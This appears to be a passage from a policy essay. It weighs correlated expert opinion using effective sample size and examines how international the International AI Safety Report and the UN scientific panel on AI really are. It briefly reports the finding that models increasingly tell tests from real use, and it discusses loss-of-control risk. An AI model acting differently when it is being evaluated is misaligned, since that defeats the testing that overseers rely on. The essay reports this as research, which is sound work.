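Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of fully independent opinions that would be as informative as a group of correlated ones. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, so that r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. If the variance of one expert's error is v, the variance of the group's average error is

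v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m independent experts it would be v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Take 100 experts from one country and assume that r is 0.2. Their effective sample size is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 / 20.8 ≈ 4.8.

So their average is about as reliable as the average of five independent experts. Adding more experts from the same country would barely help. A thousand would be equivalent to 4.98 independent experts, and the upper limit is 1/r, which is 5.

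Now suppose that 50 of the 100 come from a second country, and that the correlation is 0.2 within each country but only 0.05 between them. Each expert has 49 colleagues from the same country and 50 from the other, so the average correlation is

(49 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.05) / 99 = 12.3 / 99 ≈ 0.124,

and the effective sample size is

100 / (1 + 12.3) ≈ 7.5.

The group is no larger, but it is worth over 50% more as evidence. The table shows results under different assumptions, with the correlation within each country kept at 0.2.

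| Group of 100 experts | Correlation between countries | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All from one country | none | 4.8 |
| 50 from each of two countries | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| 50 from each of two countries | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| 50 from each of two countries | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| 90 from one country, 10 from another | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 25 from each of four countries | 0.05 | 10.5 |

Foreign experts add little if they read the same papers and trust the same tests as local experts. At a correlation of 0.15 between countries, most of the gain from including them disappears, and at 0.20 all of it does. Ten foreign experts on a panel with 90 local ones also add little, because the local experts dominate the average. Giving each country's average equal weight would raise that panel's effective sample size from 5.5 to 6.8.

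The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Suppose instead that the second country's 50 experts typically make errors twice as large, perhaps because they can't test the newest models. A simple average of all 100 is then worth only 3.1 independent experts as accurate as the first country's, while the first country's 50 would be worth 4.6 by themselves. The second group's estimates still contain some information, so giving them about 13% of the weight instead of half would raise the total to 5.0.

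Which group is less informed depends on the question, so giving a country's experts the same weight on every subject would be a mistake.

All of these correlations are assumptions. Measuring them would require collecting many forecasts from experts in each country and comparing the errors once the outcomes were known, which is feasible for next year's benchmark scores but not for human extinction. The calculation is therefore a reason to look for experts with different sources of error, but it can't be used to work out how many Chinese experts are equivalent to one American expert.

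Nationality may not be the best way to group experts. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell have signed the same IDAIS statements, and their mistakes about loss of control may be more alike than those of Yao and Gao Wen, who both work in China but disagree about how urgent the subject is.

Surveying experts from a second country can be most useful when they disagree with experts from the first. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers educated in China expected human-level AI decades sooner than those educated in the US. Unless the two groups understood the question differently, at least one group's forecast was badly wrong, and surveying only one group would not have revealed this.

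### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to get a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

Governments nominate some of the report's reviewers but don't write the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback on a draft. Senior advisers, companies and civil society groups also review the draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio, who chairs the project, is ultimately responsible for the text. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a Montreal institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat.

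The 33 writers are much less international than the advisory panel. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, lists an employer with a base in China, and none lists an employer in India, Africa or Latin America. Most of the other Chinese contributions come from advisers. In July 2025, the UK government listed Zeng Yi as China's nominee to the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are two of the 24 senior advisers. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

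Zeng, Yao and Zhang had all warned publicly about extreme risks before they took part in the assessment. Their participation shows that respected Chinese scientists were willing to help, but the three are not a cross-section of Chinese opinion. Readers also can't tell which sentences changed because of their comments.

The American role had become less clear by 2026. The July 2025 list includes a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, but Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the nominating countries. Their list may be incomplete. However, many American researchers wrote or reviewed parts of the text.

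Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI capabilities keep improving, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control but could not yet cause it. They don't claim that every contributor accepts each of these specific findings. The only belief they attribute to all contributors is that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary to realise its benefits and reduce its risks, which hardly anyone would deny. It would therefore be wrong to quote a sentence from the report as the opinion of Yao or Zhang.

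The UK government (2024) published procedures under which the writers should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views. Bengio and colleagues explain disagreement most clearly for loss of control. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This breakdown is more useful than an average probability because researchers can study each question separately.

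Bengio and colleagues refer only to "some" experts and "others", without giving numbers or saying which countries the two sides come from. The report is therefore good evidence that the disagreement exists, but no evidence that Chinese experts take one side more often than American experts do.

The choice of subjects also affects what readers take to be the consensus. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio narrowed the second to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible, but it means loss of control is prominent because of the report's scope, not because the contributors ranked it above bias or privacy.

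### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to IISD, an institute that reports on international negotiations, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, following proposals from the Secretary-General. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other country represented has one. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

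The panel's members wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) with help from drafting staff. They had about three months, and met once in person and more than 60 times online. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives the publication date as 1 July.

One Chinese member, Song Haitao, heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a UN-affiliated centre for industrial AI. *AI Safety in China #26* describes him as an advocate of including poorer countries in AI governance. The other, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institution that the Zhejiang provincial government set up. Concordia AI sees both men as focused on applying AI, building countries' capacity to use it and governing it through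 institutions.

Song and Wang don't necessarily dismiss the danger. In 2024 Wang signed a declaration calling for global cooperation on AI safety risks, and he has argued that discussions of risk should include countries' opportunities to develop AI. Still, Song and Wang have very different profiles from Zeng, Yao and Zhang, although all five are senior figures in Chinese AI. A reader who inferred "the Chinese view" from the UN panel's membership would get a different impression from one who inferred it from the International AI Safety Report.

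The two panels are not independent. Besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany worked on both. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and then joined the UN panel. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly and uses its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. Both panels rely on METR's measurements of how fast AI agents are improving. So their agreement that agents are improving quickly and that testing is falling behind is much weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

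For some claims, even the 40 UN members depend on very few sources. Their account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws cites an Anthropic announcement and an article by Mozilla, which used the model to repair its Firefox browser. Mozilla's experience is a useful check on Anthropic's claims, since its engineers had to confirm and fix the flaws. But because the members relied on the same two accounts, their agreement doesn't count as 40 independent tests of the model.

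A member's country can also be a poor guide to where that person works. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least nine members from other countries hold posts at American universities or companies. The Senegalese and Latvian members are at Princeton, the Iranian member is at Carnegie Mellon, and the French member works for Google DeepMind in Paris. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America. These members may know much about their home countries that their colleagues don't, but they probably share many of those colleagues' technical assumptions.

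A United Nations press release describes the members as independent of any government, company or institution. They have promised not to take instructions, which is a real protection, but members who work at Meta, Microsoft or the Russian bank Sberbank can still be influenced by what they learned from their employer and by concern for its success.

### Priorities in other regions

China and the United States develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so most other countries depend on systems that they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. The UN panel calls this an AI divide and argues that it concerns influence over the technology as well as access to it. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

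The table pairs some members' fields of work with findings about their regions. Biographies show what people study, which is only a rough guide to what they consider most important.

| Region | What some members work on | A finding in the UN panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online; Mark Coeckelbergh studies AI ethics | Danish data showed almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages |
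| India | Balaraman Ravindran studies responsible AI and reinforcement learning | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease, with follow-up care from an existing network |
| Africa | Vukosi Marivate promotes AI made by Africans for Africans; Joyce Nakatumba Nabende heads an AI centre in Uganda | Machine translation into Tigrinya turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Latin America | Teresa Ludermir studies neural networks and responsible AI; Loreto Bravo directs a data science institute in Chile | Urban, educated workers in formal jobs are the most exposed to generative AI |

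The African finding is the best example of what a panel from two countries could miss. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A laboratory in California or Beijing could test a model thoroughly in English and Chinese and still release one that gives unsafe answers in Tigrinya. People who know such languages are more likely to notice the problem, and their errors are probably less correlated with the developers'.

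According to the UN panel, American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have had relative employment declines of roughly 15%. The Danish result differs, which suggests that institutions matter as well as the technology. Forecasters who used only American data might have wrongly predicted the same decline everywhere.

The International AI Safety Report includes a statement from India's government, in a foreword by the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw. He wrote that safety in India and other developing countries is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and called for responsible openness of models and fair access to data and computing power. The foreword is evidence of official priorities rather than of what Indian scientists think, and Ravindran may or may not share those priorities.

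This evidence suggests that experts in Kampala or Santiago would draw up a different list of the most urgent problems. It doesn't show that experts outside China and the United States are unconcerned about loss of control. The UN panel's 36 members from other countries helped write its warning that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking.

### Whether nominated panels speak for governments

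A sceptic could object, with some basis, that panels like these represent governments or publish only what nobody disputes. More than half of the people on the July 2025 list for the International AI Safety Report worked for governments or international organisations. The General Assembly, whose delegates answer to their governments, chose the UN panel's members. It also barred the panel from considering military AI, and leaving out the most divisive subject makes agreement easier to reach.

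The usual reply is that governments choose a panel's members but don't control what it writes. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line, but neither AI panel gives them that power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting a separate advisory council review the UN panel's annual report and add footnotes, as a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy. The panel itself had full discretion over the content of its preliminary report. Members also don't always follow their governments' positions. The US government called the UN panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, but two American professors serve on it.

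The content gives the reply more support, because the United Nations panel included three points that a panel keeping only undisputed claims would probably have dropped. It cited a study which found that language models describe countries with tighter media control more favourably, which is awkward for China. It discussed the "coercive power" of a country that can withdraw computing power from others, which is awkward for the United States, since it has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. It also concluded that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, although the founder of Alibaba Cloud was on the panel.

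However, the members declared only a "broad consensus", and none of them had to endorse every point. Wang Jian may have objected to the conclusion about open models and lost the argument.

The UN panel addressed loss of control but seems to have understated how much experts disagree about it. Its members wrote that the risk grows significantly as systems gain autonomy, but unlike Bengio and colleagues five months earlier, they didn't set out the sceptics' case. Their examples of questions that science can't yet answer confidently include jobs, productivity and biological misuse, but not the likelihood of losing control of AI. The reason may be lack of time, or the influence of a co-chair who is well known for his concern about the subject. The panel's diverse membership did not guarantee a full record of the disagreement.

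Governments can also influence a panel by favouring experts whose interests suit them, without editing its text. For example, a government that would rather discuss economic development than extinction can send people who already prefer that subject. Nobody outside the process can rule this out for any country on either panel.

For these reasons, a panel's statements are more informative than its omissions. If people with opposed interests keep a claim, it has probably survived some attempt to remove it, which is close to what Goldman's test requires. They may omit a risk because they judged it small, ran out of time or wanted to avoid a quarrel.

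### Facts, priorities and policy

Experts can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree about what matters most and what to do. Both panels accept that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. The UN panel adds that open models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that no foreign company can cut off access to them. A security official in Washington might conclude from these facts that powerful models should stay closed, while a health ministry in Kigali might conclude from the same facts that it should never rely on a closed one.

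Effective sample size applies only to questions of fact, because it measures how close an average is likely to be to the true answer. There is no true answer to how much access to medicine is worth compared with a lower risk of cyberattacks. Factual questions require experts with independent sources of information, and two well-chosen laboratories might be enough. The people who would bear the consequences need a say in setting priorities, whether or not their views are independent. The UN panel's wide membership is therefore more valuable for deciding what to study than for establishing what a particular model can do.

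Readers also choose what to emphasise in a shared text. Xu (2026), in the China Daily article *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, presented international coordination as a central theme of the International AI Safety Report and highlighted its coverage of China's safety framework. The British minister Kanishka Narayan stressed trust, adoption and prosperity in his foreword to the report. Both descriptions fit the report, but neither shows how its contributors rank the risks.

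Both panels say they don't recommend policies. Mila reports that the UN panel's co-chairs described their work as a common baseline of evidence for all governments. But evidence is hard to separate from policy in practice. The UN panel also wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is effectively a policy recommendation.

Neither panel endorsed or rejected a slowdown, and both published before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared at the end of July 2026, so it would be wrong to cite either as an expert consensus for or against Amodei's plan. The UN panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, so it could ask its members about such questions before its next annual report. That report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.
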